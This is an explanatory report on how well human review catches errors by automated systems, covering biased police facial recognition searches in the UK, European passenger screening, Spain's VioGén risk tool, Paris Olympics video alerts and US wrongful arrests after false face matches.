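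The defence rested largely on human review. The Council had reissued its training and guidance, and its lead was "confident these safeguards protect the public from the identified bias". But review could equalise the risk only if it were far more accurate for Black subjects than for white subjects, because the laboratory found false matches about 137 times as often for Black subjects. If reviewers wrongly accepted 30% of the false matches for white subjects, they would have to accept only about 0.2% of those for Black subjects. Even the specialist examiners in White and colleagues' passport experiment were far less accurate than that.

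The safeguards could still make the biased setting less dangerous, though not fair. But the November 2026 inspection found that police did not apply them consistently.

### What an operator could have known

Suppose an operator runs 400 searches a year for suspects who are not in the database, 300 for white suspects, 50 for Asian and 50 for Black. At the laboratory's rates, about five of these searches would return a false match, and nearly all five would involve an Asian or Black suspect. The pattern would be obvious in a table, but the operator does not know which suspects are missing from the database. The false matches would be spread over the year and mixed with true ones, and the operator may never hear what investigators concluded about them.

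When police raised the threshold, users could see that they were getting fewer possible matches, but not which innocent people no longer appeared. Their feedback was therefore likely to contain complaints about lost leads and very little about the errors avoided, even if every user was honest and conscientious. This may help explain why the higher threshold lasted such a short time.

Operators could have learned about the bias only from someone with access to the test results, which were not widely shared. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it that December. By then, chief constables had known about the bias for a year, but the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says the regulator had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police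 bodies.

An operator who knew about the bias could have compared faces more slowly or asked a colleague for a second opinion, which might have prevented individual mistakes. This would not have changed which faces the software returned, and national police leaders had the authority to set the threshold. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, operators lacked both epistemic access to the bias and causal power over its source.

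The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from another supplier, Idemia, and says tests found no statistically significant bias in it. The police were still trialling it in November 2026, and the inspectors want a new national system in place by December 2027. If the replacement performs as well in use as in the tests, it will do more to equalise the risk than any instruction to operators to be careful.

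### Whether the bias led to wrongful arrests

Biometric Update reports that the inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the algorithm's bias had played a part in any wrongful arrest. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Council documents seen by Liberty Investigates. But nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. The APCC leads accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

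Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, who was innocent, after a retrospective facial recognition search. His case alone cannot show whether bias was the cause, because the software also returns wrong matches for white suspects. To detect bias, inspectors would need to compare many searches, with data on each suspect's apparent ethnic group, the match threshold used, the candidates returned, the operator's decision, the corroborating evidence and the eventual outcome. They would also need to include people whom police questioned and released, because arrest is only the most visible kind of harm.

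Forces that could not say whether searches helped them solve crimes were unlikely to hold such records. The inspectors' statement therefore does not establish whether harm occurred. It also weakens the police chiefs' assurance that human safeguards were protecting the public. That assurance might be right, but supporting it would require the same missing records.

### Photographs that police should have deleted

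The photographs in the national database were not originally designed as a facial recognition collection. In 2013, Alastair MacGregor, then the biometrics commissioner, learned at a meeting of police chiefs that they had uploaded 12 million custody images and that facial searching had begun five days earlier. He warned that legal and political problems might well follow. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* also quotes his successor, Paul Wiles, who wrote in 2017 that the varying quality of the images risked "false intelligence or wrongful allegations".

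Despite the High Court's 2012 ruling, a later commissioner still warned about innocent people's photographs in an annual report, which Biometric Update's *London police tout success of FRT* covered in 2024. In 2026 the inspectors again found images that were still searchable even though police should have deleted them under the existing rules.

An unlawfully retained image can produce an accurate match. Suppose police arrest a woman, release her without charge and fail to delete her photograph as they should. Years later, the software identifies her in footage from a shop where something went missing, and the operator correctly confirms the match. Whether she is a witness or a thief, she has become part of an investigation through a photograph that police had no right to search. Comparing the faces again would not reveal that the photograph should have been deleted.

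The fault is easier to correct in the database. Police could delete every image whose retention period has passed, or block it from searches until someone reviews its status. Neither requires better face matching. Fourteen years after the ruling, the police plainly know what the problem is but have not corrected it.

### Audits by the data protection regulator

The ICO began a series of audits in 2025. It started with South Wales and Gwent, then published findings on Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester and finally the Metropolitan Police. The forces agreed to be audited. In the West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester audits, the auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. The audits covered compliance with data protection law, so a good rating is evidence of sound procedures rather than of accurate face matching.

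Many of the findings were favourable. The Information Commissioner's Office said of the audits before the Metropolitan Police's that forces generally had a documented lawful basis, took care not to use more data than live deployments needed, and had procedures for reporting data breaches. South Wales and Gwent did especially well. Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that the regulator found their processes gave a "high level of assurance".

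Greater Manchester Police was rated "reasonable" for live facial recognition but only "limited" for retrospective searches. It had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined staff roles. This matters for human review because, without a written division of duties, an operator and an investigator can easily leave the same check to each other. West Yorkshire Police was rated "reasonable" for both technologies, and HMICFRS later praised its software for managing and analysing searches.

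The audits conducted before the Metropolitan Police audit produced 107 recommendations, of which forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. The regulator wanted forces to log all their use of the technology, set standards for image quality and check accuracy regularly. A force that did all this would have much of the information that the inspectorate could not find. However, forces may not have carried out every recommendation they accepted, and the regulator is still following up with some of them.

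The audit of the Metropolitan Police, published in November 2026, again found more problems with retrospective searches than with live cameras. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* describes the regulator's executive summary. The auditors rated both uses "reasonable" overall and noted that the force had policies and data protection impact assessments in place and regularly assessed the technology. But they made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches and 11 on live ones. The 18 included all three recommendations marked "urgent" and 11 marked high priority.

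The force's data protection officer, who should provide independent advice on how it handles personal data, appeared to be "detached from the oversight and management" of retrospective searches. Staff said they searched the national database only when the force's internal system had found no match, but the force had not properly documented this process. This order affects the reviewer's task because a suspect missing from the internal system may also be missing from the national one, which adds millions more people who could resemble the suspect. Without a record of both searches, an auditor could not tell how many faces an operator had rejected before accepting one.

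For live facial recognition, the force did not refresh training or officially record who had completed it. A commander could therefore tell the public that trained officers assess every alert, but would not have the records to prove it. The auditors also could not "gain assurance" that investigators followed the rules on keeping probe images. These images can show someone the police have already ruled out, and a missed manual review could leave them on file.

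The published summaries leave important questions unanswered. After the first audit, Computer Weekly asked the ICO how well police were assessing whether deployments were necessary and proportionate, and how they kept unlawfully held custody photographs off watchlists. The ICO did not answer either question.

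## Operating records of other screening and alert systems

The audits and inspections of police facial recognition give no national figure for how often operators reject a match. Better records exist for some other security systems. European staff who review flagged air passengers dismiss about four in five of the flags. Spanish police officers kept a computer's estimate of domestic-violence risk in 95% of cases, but neither figure is enough to show whether review works.

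### Air passengers in Europe

Airlines send governments the booking data of people flying into or out of the European Union, including their route, luggage and means of payment. Each country's Passenger Information Unit uses software to compare the data with police databases and to look for patterns, such as a last-minute ticket, paid for in cash, on a route that drug traffickers use. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires staff to review every match individually "by non-automated means" before another authority receives it.

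In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and staff passed on 0.11%, according to a European Commission review (2020). Staff therefore discarded about 81% of the people flagged. The 2018 figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so they discarded about 84%.

Of every million passengers in 2019, about 5,900 set off an alert, and 4,800 of those went no further. This is good evidence that reviewers did not simply approve the software's alerts. Their task was also easier than comparing two faces, because one common false match is a traveller with the same name as a wanted person, and other details in the booking can help tell the two apart.

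But the same figures show that the software flagged more than five people for each one the reviewers thought worth passing on. The Commission itself says a false match intrudes on a passenger more than storing the data does, because a member of staff looks at the data. Review spared those 4,800 people a possible airport check, but an official had already examined their travel plans.

A rejection rate can fall because the software has improved, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose a unit improves its name matching so that the software flags 1,500 people per million instead of 5,900, and reviewers still pass on the same 1,100. The share they discard falls from 81% to 27%, and officials open 4,400 fewer bookings per million people.

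The Commission argued that the small share passed on showed that the screening was targeted and limited the intrusion for most travellers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, replied that the results had to be judged against the mass of data processed. Both points are fair, but human review helps only the passengers whom the software flags by mistake.

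### What happened after review in Germany

Germany publishes more detail. The federal government's answer to questions in parliament, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), covers about 177 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. The previous year's figures are in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2025).

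| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from police databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share discarded | 58% | 59% |

German reviewers passed on 87,845 of 441,608 hits in 2022 and discarded the other 80%, according to a Deutscher Bundestag document. The recorded discard rate has been much lower since then, but a change in counting could explain much of the fall. The 2022 figure counts hits, while the later ones count cases, and one passenger's journey can produce several hits.

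The government does not say how many of the discarded cases came from patterns. This gap matters because a pattern can cast suspicion on someone who is not on any wanted list. In October 2025 the unit was using 83 patterns, one of them for almost four years. Pattern cases made up only about 2% of the total in 2025, so reviewers could have rejected all or none of them without much effect on the overall rate.

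The answers do not give the time spent on each case, but staffing sets a rough upper limit. If all 100 posts were filled and everyone did nothing but review cases for seven hours a day, 220 days a year, each case would get about 37 minutes. The real average must be lower, since the staff also handled more than 7,000 search requests in 2025. Reviewers still have far more time than the few seconds an officer has with a live facial recognition alert, and the data arrive a day or two before the flight.

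A case that reviewers accept may still be wrong. In 2025 police and customs officers met 12,819 passengers who were the person sought and took action, including 5,408 open checks and 1,556 arrests. A further 76,204 referrals concerned objects, a category that would include stolen travel documents, and the government has not evaluated their outcomes. If it counts referrals and cases in the same way, it does not know the outcome of about three-quarters of the cases its reviewers accepted.

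Reviewers may not know how their cases turned out either. The Commission found that authorities in some countries gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. One country reported that its authorities thought they had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases.

The German answer for 2025 also mentions no check of the roughly 147,000 cases that reviewers discarded. The federal police separately compare passport data from some flights with wanted lists, which produced 20,161 hits on people in 2025. An auditor could check the discarded cases by looking for passengers in that group whom the reviewers had already dismissed.

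The number of passengers covered by the screening in Germany rose by 15% in a year, and by the end of 2025 the system processed every incoming route from other EU countries. The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on such screening, and the EDPB's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) summarises them.

### Domestic-violence risk in Spain

Spain introduced VioGén in 2007, according to San Martín Segura (2023). When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers questions about the case, such as whether the man has shown controlling behaviour. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines what protection the police offer.

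Officers using Spain's Viogén system could raise the computed risk level but not lower it, and they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces that figure to a 2014 study. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) and the Eticas Foundation's outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, give the same figure. Unless they used a newer source, they repeat the 2014 finding and do not independently confirm it. Spain has since redesigned the system, so the 2014 figure cannot show how officers use the new version.

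The 95% figure alone does not prove the Eticas Foundation's conclusion that the system, not the officer, decides which protection a woman gets, though the conclusion may be right. If the formula set the level too low in 5% of cases and correctly in the rest, an officer who raised exactly those cases would keep 95% of its results, and so would an officer who raised the wrong 5%.

The rule against lowering the level also hides some disagreement. If officers thought the score was too low in 5% of cases and too high in another 15%, they would disagree with one score in five, but the log would show 95% acceptance because it records only the changes they are allowed to make. The rule makes sense for safety because it stops officers from downgrading a danger the formula has flagged, but it means that review can correct only scores that are too low.

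VioGén also differs from passenger screening in its source of information. The officer has usually heard the woman's account and then supplied every answer the formula uses, so it is unsurprising if the officer's judgement and the score agree. If the officer has missed something or the woman was too frightened to mention it, both will probably be wrong in the same way. An officer who thinks a case is serious might also answer a doubtful question in the way that raises the score, which would amount to an unlogged override.

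Other evidence suggests that low scores deserved more scrutiny. In the Eticas audit, 45% of cases received the lowest level, at which the system finds no appreciable risk. The foundation also counted 71 women murdered between 2003 and 2021 who had reported violence but had not received a risk level that brought police protection. The count begins four years before VioGén did, so the system cannot be responsible for all of these failures. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score for Lobna Hemid in 2022, seven weeks before her husband killed her. It also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

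Counting killings is an incomplete check on cases where officers left the risk level unchanged, because it misses women who suffered further violence and survived. Outcomes are also hard to interpret where an officer raised the level. If the police then protect the woman and nothing happens, the officer may have prevented an attack or overestimated the danger. The Markup reports that critics object to evaluations by researchers who work on the tool with the Spanish government. Having an independent specialist assess a sample of cases without seeing the score would give a better idea of what officers had missed.

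### Video alerts at the Paris Olympics

France allowed police and transport operators to test software that checks camera images for certain events, including people on railway tracks, dense crowds and abandoned bags. The software did not identify individuals. An official evaluation committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), gives figures for the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes.

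The case for such software is easy to see. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

| User and period | Alerts | Judged false | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 25% | 14 referred to the command post |
| SNCF, Olympics | 989 | Under 20% | 3 interventions |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 431 | 10% | 55 led the control room to act |

The users supplied these statistics themselves, and the committee warns that the figures depend on how each user set up its cameras and defined a false alert. The Paris police kept no such statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

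RATP's figures show why "rejected" needs a definition. Staff referred only 14 of the 1,569 events that the software detected correctly. In most of the other cases, the event was unimportant or other staff were already there. SNCF had a similar experience with abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics. Of 270 alerts, 168 were false. The other 102 (38%) were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment, and only 21 (8% of all alerts) were worth an operator's attention.

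The software mistook puddles and benches for luggage, and sometimes did the same with people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people. An operator can correct such a mistake at a glance, but a fixed object like a bench can keep triggering alerts. The committee found that repeated alerts forced staff into pointless checks. RATP's supplier set a minimum interval of 30 seconds between alerts of the same kind from the same place.

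Operators saw the image and the type of event, but the software did not mark what had caused the alert. RATP would have liked a marker. SNCF preferred its staff to examine the image without the software's influence, which is reasonable given the experiments on displayed answers. A marker would probably save time when the cause is a small bag in a crowded hall. The trial could have compared the two methods, but none of the users could choose between them.

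At the Cannes film festival, the system raised too many alerts for any kind of display to help. Operators handled 25,639 of the 37,194 alerts, leaving 11,555 (31%) unhandled, and none of those they handled required anyone to go to the scene. The city later chose its cameras better and raised the alert threshold, which staff described as a decisive improvement. Across all its events, Cannes sent officers to check one alert, for a suspected weapon at the Christmas market that was in fact a blunt toy sword won at a stall.

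RATP went further and set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts of that kind during the Olympics, so its results cannot show whether the software would have recognised a dangerous movement. The committee found that missed events were generally difficult to measure. The published totals also do not show whether a second person reviewed alerts that an operator had dismissed.

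The committee called the operational benefit limited but real. It counted very few interventions that would not have happened without the software, including one by the Paris police, and thought the unusually large police presence partly explained the low number. It argued that counting only interventions understates the benefit, since checking an alert can itself help prevent an incident. Dumortier (2026) writes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that the software made no significant contribution to the security of the Games.

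The 2023 law behind the trial authorised it until 31 March 2025. French senators who reviewed the trial found its results too limited to justify either keeping the technology permanently or abandoning it, and leaned towards extending the trial. A later Assemblée nationale report on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games discusses using the trial there.

### Alerts that no analyst sees

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks, have the same problem as Cannes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are real intrusions. A centre could therefore dismiss almost every alert and still be right almost every time.

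Researchers have concentrated on reducing that load. Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications and sorted the methods into filtering alerts, ranking them, connecting related ones and using generative AI to assist the analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests language-model agents that each receive one alert, search the network's security records for evidence and decide whether the alert is a real threat.

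Such a test measures how the agent performs, but not what analysts do with its conclusions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studies how practitioners see language models and their risks. This may help explain why analysts trust or distrust a tool, but it cannot replace a log of their decisions. Evidence comparable to the passenger figures would need to include the agent's verdict, the analyst's verdict, the time between them and what investigators eventually found.

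Even that log would be incomplete if the agent could close alerts by itself. In passenger screening, a person makes every dismissal after the software flags someone, but here the agent would make most of them. An analyst's override rate would cover only the alerts the agent passed on.

Random checks would not easily find the intrusions an agent wrongly dismisses. Suppose an agent closes 19,600 of 20,000 alerts a day and wrongly dismisses one real intrusion every ten days. Analysts who recheck 200 randomly chosen closed alerts a day have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Rechecking the alerts the agent was least sure about would work better, provided the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the team discovers the intrusion another way, they can trace it back to the closed alert, but by then the attacker has had time to do damage.

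## Cases in which human review did not prevent harm

Operating records count the alerts that reviewers reject, but rarely show how everyone missed a particular mistake. Lawsuits, official apologies and newspaper investigations sometimes do, because they reconstruct each decision between the software's output and the harm. These cases do not show how often review fails, because successful reviews do not end up in court. When a reviewer rejects a wrong match, the person in the photograph normally never hears about it.

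| Failure | What goes wrong | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgment | A reviewer examines a wrong output and accepts it | Alvi Choudhury, Robert Williams, Robert Dillon |
| Lost message | Somebody knows a vital fact, but the person who acts does not | Angela Lipps, a school in Baltimore County |
| Too little time | Reviewers have only seconds for a serious decision | Lavender, as Israeli officers described it |
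| Instruction to defer | The organisation ranks the output above contrary evidence | Mobile Fortify, as a congressman described it |
| Unlawful aim | Reviewers do what the programme asks, but its purpose is unlawful | Visas of foreign students in the US |

### Alvi Choudhury in Southampton

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had searched the Police National Database for the man in the CCTV footage, and facial recognition software returned Choudhury's custody photograph. Investigating officers compared the images, decided they showed the same man and had Hampshire police arrest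 him.

Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. His solicitor, Gould, adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the custody photograph was more than four years old and that Choudhury had no convictions. Choudhury offered the arresting officers evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody.

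The investigators had the best chance to prevent the arrest. They were not responding to a live alert, and a call to Choudhury's employer might have cleared him. He spent nearly ten hours in custody. He says the Thames Valley officers who interviewed him told him they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. If so, a simple visual comparison ruled him out, but only after the arrest.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it was based on the officers' own visual assessment and not on racial profiling. The force had earlier told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". These statements could both be true, since a biased search can return the wrong person and an officer can then accept the match. But the force defended the arrest by citing the human check that had failed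 to catch the error. An officer also told Choudhury there was no need to raise the case as part of wider learning, because facial recognition was already under strategic review.

Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. Police took another photograph when they arrested him again, and he fears it will lead to a third arrest.

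South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours. Liberty Investigates reports that facial recognition software had ranked him 32nd on its candidate list. Whoever selected him had passed over 31 faces that the software ranked as more similar, so blindly following the ranking cannot explain the mistake.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In 2018 a thief stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan searched for the thief's face using facial recognition software, received hundreds of possible matches, and wrongly picked Robert Williams. She could explain her choice in far more detail than the software could. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips.

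Detroit police then showed photographs of six men, including Williams, to a store employee, who also picked him. The employee had not witnessed the theft and had only seen the surveillance video, according to BridgeDetroit. The examiner had judged the same footage, so the employee's identification added no new evidence. Police arrested Williams in January 2020.

A genuine eyewitness would not have solved the problem. In a presentation, psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald compares facial recognition with fingerprints (Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*). If a fingerprint leads police to the wrong man, there is no reason to expect him to look like the culprit, so a witness can provide an independent check. But facial recognition picks people because they resemble the culprit, so a witness can't provide that check.

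Suppose witnesses at a lineup pick 60% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent suspects who were found through a fingerprint. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick half of them, an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

Detroit police told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that officers had followed the general policies then in force and that the department later wrote a specific policy with three sign-offs. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, says in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that the city had no facial recognition policy at the time of the search.

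A policy alone did not prevent wrongful arrests in Detroit. In 2019 the city's police commissioners approved rules under which a match was only a lead and never sufficient for an arrest. In February 2023, police there still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. Fitzgerald's slides show that in each of the city's three known wrongful arrests, a witness had picked a photograph. An officer could therefore follow the rule by adding a witness identification that was almost bound to agree with the software.

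### The rules in the Detroit settlement

Without admitting liability, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to new rules. The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them until June 2028. Most of them address a particular step in his case.

| What happened to Williams | What the rules require |
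|---|---|
| Police searched for a shop thief | Searches only for homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion |
| An examiner picked him from hundreds of photographs | A second examiner and a supervisor must agree and sign |
| The person who viewed the lineup had not seen the theft | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view one |
| The match led directly to the lineup | A supervisor must first confirm other reliable evidence against the suspect |
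| The match and the lineup led to his arrest | An arrest needs further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders |

The photograph in a lineup cannot come from the facial search, and the officer presenting the lineup must not know who the suspect is. Nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.

The examiner's report must warn that every match is false if the culprit is not in the database. It must show the original probe image, any editing and anything that makes the image less reliable. It must also state how many other photographs of the candidate the database holds and when police took them. This helps a reviewer because if the database holds six pictures of a man and the software returned only one, the resemblance may come from the angle or the light. Police must attach the report to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if they bring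 charges, so later reviewers also learn how police found the suspect.

The settlement required police to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify a prosecutor if they found no independent evidence. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit but did not immediately supply a summary of the findings. A published count of the arrests and warrants that lacked independent support would have been much better evidence than any single case.

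Detroit police made 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department credits the stricter rules for the decline, so the rules may have mainly prevented searches rather than improved the review of matches. The department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions the technology produced, so it is impossible to tell whether fewer searches left more crimes unsolved.

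Fewer searches could also give reviewers less practice. Fitzgerald cites the 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, in which professional reviewers who handled more than 50 cases a day had a 10% error rate, compared with 24% for those who handled ten or fewer. This may be because better reviewers get more cases, but a police force that rarely searches might still do better to use a specialist unit elsewhere. The new rules would still require evidence beyond that unit's opinion.

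The settlement leaves the two commanders some discretion. The approval form lists kinds of evidence to tick, including DNA matches and witness statements, but the commanders must still judge whether that evidence is strong. Their approval can become as routine as an operator's.

### How many police departments arrest without corroboration

The Washington Post made the most systematic count so far. It identified 75 US police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records of 17 were too vague to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

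The 65% figure is the share of departments with usable records that had made at least one arrest on an AI match alone, not the share of their arrests that lacked corroboration. Across all 40 departments, the share would be 37.5% if none of the 17 unclear departments had done this and 80% if all of them had. Departments that share detailed records may also differ from those that don't. Some departments denied making arrests on AI matches alone but did not provide supporting documents.

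The newspaper also examined eight wrongful arrests. Police failed to check alibis in six and to collect key evidence in five, according to Fortune (2025). They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another possible suspect.

By 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU had listed 14 publicly known wrongful arrests, at least seven of which followed lineups tainted by facial recognition. The organisation's count rose to at least 15 in June 2026. These are minimum figures because police often do not tell suspects how they found them. Calculating a rate would require the number of searches.

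### Robert Dillon in Florida

An investigator can look for corroboration of a facial recognition match, find evidence against it and still ask for an arrest. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A facial recognition search returned Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away, and a police report gave the match 93% confidence, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The image used for the search was a phone photograph of a screen showing security footage, and the face was partly in shadow.

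According to Dillon's lawsuit, the investigator, Scott O'Connell, searched licence plate records and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area within 48 hours of the incident. The restaurant's manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, which made a man from the other end of the state an unlikely match. The suspect had also picked up an order placed in advance, but according to the lawsuit, police never asked McDonald's for the payment or account records.

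Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* reports that a witness picked Dillon from a photo lineup. O'Connell applied for a warrant. According to the complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, O'Connell left out critical evidence in Dillon's favour. If so, the judge who issued the warrant could not weigh it. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer showed that he had been at work. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, one of the agencies involved, declined to comment on the pending litigation.

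Better software probably would not have changed O'Connell's decision much. The failed plate search was contrary evidence, but it was easy to explain away because the suspect might have borrowed a car. "93%" also sounds conclusive to anyone who mistakes a similarity score for a probability.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky

The newest US ruling concerns a search that used a much better image. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and a camera recorded his unobstructed face. The search linked the image to a custody photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile under another name. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a Spanish-language account in Diario Judicial, says the two men in the court's images had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair.

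Detective Ryan Kilmer wrote in the criminal complaint that he had found the photograph "using investigative tools" and that the men matched. A judge would not learn from that wording that the tool was facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. A grand jury also reviewed the case and indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he proved that he had been working in Nebraska.

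In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. The judge held that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage the judge had to assume Osorio's account was true, so Kilmer can still contest the facts.

The Florence police department already had a policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Yet The Washington Post had found four earlier cases in which police there arrested people without independent corroboration. One person had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still pending. The local prosecutor told the newspaper that officers must be allowed to use common sense.

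### When the face match may be correct

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she says she had never been. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had used facial recognition on photographs from fake IDs that suspects had presented. The search returned Lipps, and West Fargo passed her name to Fargo's detectives. Fargo's police chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched surveillance images of the people in the banks.

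The software had therefore searched for the person pictured on the document, whereas the detectives needed to know who had carried it into the bank. A reviewer could have carefully compared Lipps with the document photograph and correctly confirmed the match, but still learned nothing about the fraudster. It was vital to know which picture West Fargo had searched, and one phone call could have established this.

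Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that she did not look like the person in the surveillance footage and that no bank witness had identified her (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). West Fargo's detectives had a similar case and the same lead but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, which suggests that human review could have worked in Fargo too.

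The chief admitted mistakes and banned the use of other police departments' facial recognition, but did not apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still open. His interim successor later told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had adopted a formal policy.

In two Florida cases, police correctly identified the man in an image, but he had not committed the crime. In Jacksonville, somebody posing online as a 38-year-old father sent the father's photographs to an undercover officer who was pretending to be a child. Facial recognition led police to the father, and they arrested him. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that a judge approved the warrant and prosecutors brought charges, which they later dropped. In Miami, a bank sent police the wrong surveillance clip, and they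 identified Jason Vernau, who had been cashing a legitimate cheque. Miami police opened an internal investigation.

Information about a match can also get lost as it passes between agencies. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail after a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her, Yu and Wessler write. An officer may take that word to mean that the person knew her.

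### A cancelled alert at a school in Baltimore County

In October 2025 a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a teenager's crisp packet for a weapon. Omnilert, which supplies the system, said its reviewers had looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team. The district's reviewers saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.

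The principal told parents in a letter that she had reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. According to news reports, she had not realised that the safety team had cancelled the alert. Armed police handcuffed the student, Taki Allen, and searched him before they found the packet.

The company's reviewers misjudged the alert and the district's reviewers corrected the mistake, but the correction did not stop the police. In a log of decisions, this alert would count as a successful override. The district's reviewers could recognise the mistake but had no control over what people did with the earlier warning. Automatically sending the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert, and requiring the principal to check the alert's status before calling the police, would have addressed the fault.

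Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, and the school superintendent said the same of the program. That reasonably describes the alert and its review, but it is a strange way to describe a process that ended with an unarmed boy in handcuffs. The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

### Mobile Fortify and the weight of a match

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces and search government records for their identity and immigration status. Agents can also question the person and look at their documents, so they have plenty of evidence to check the result against.

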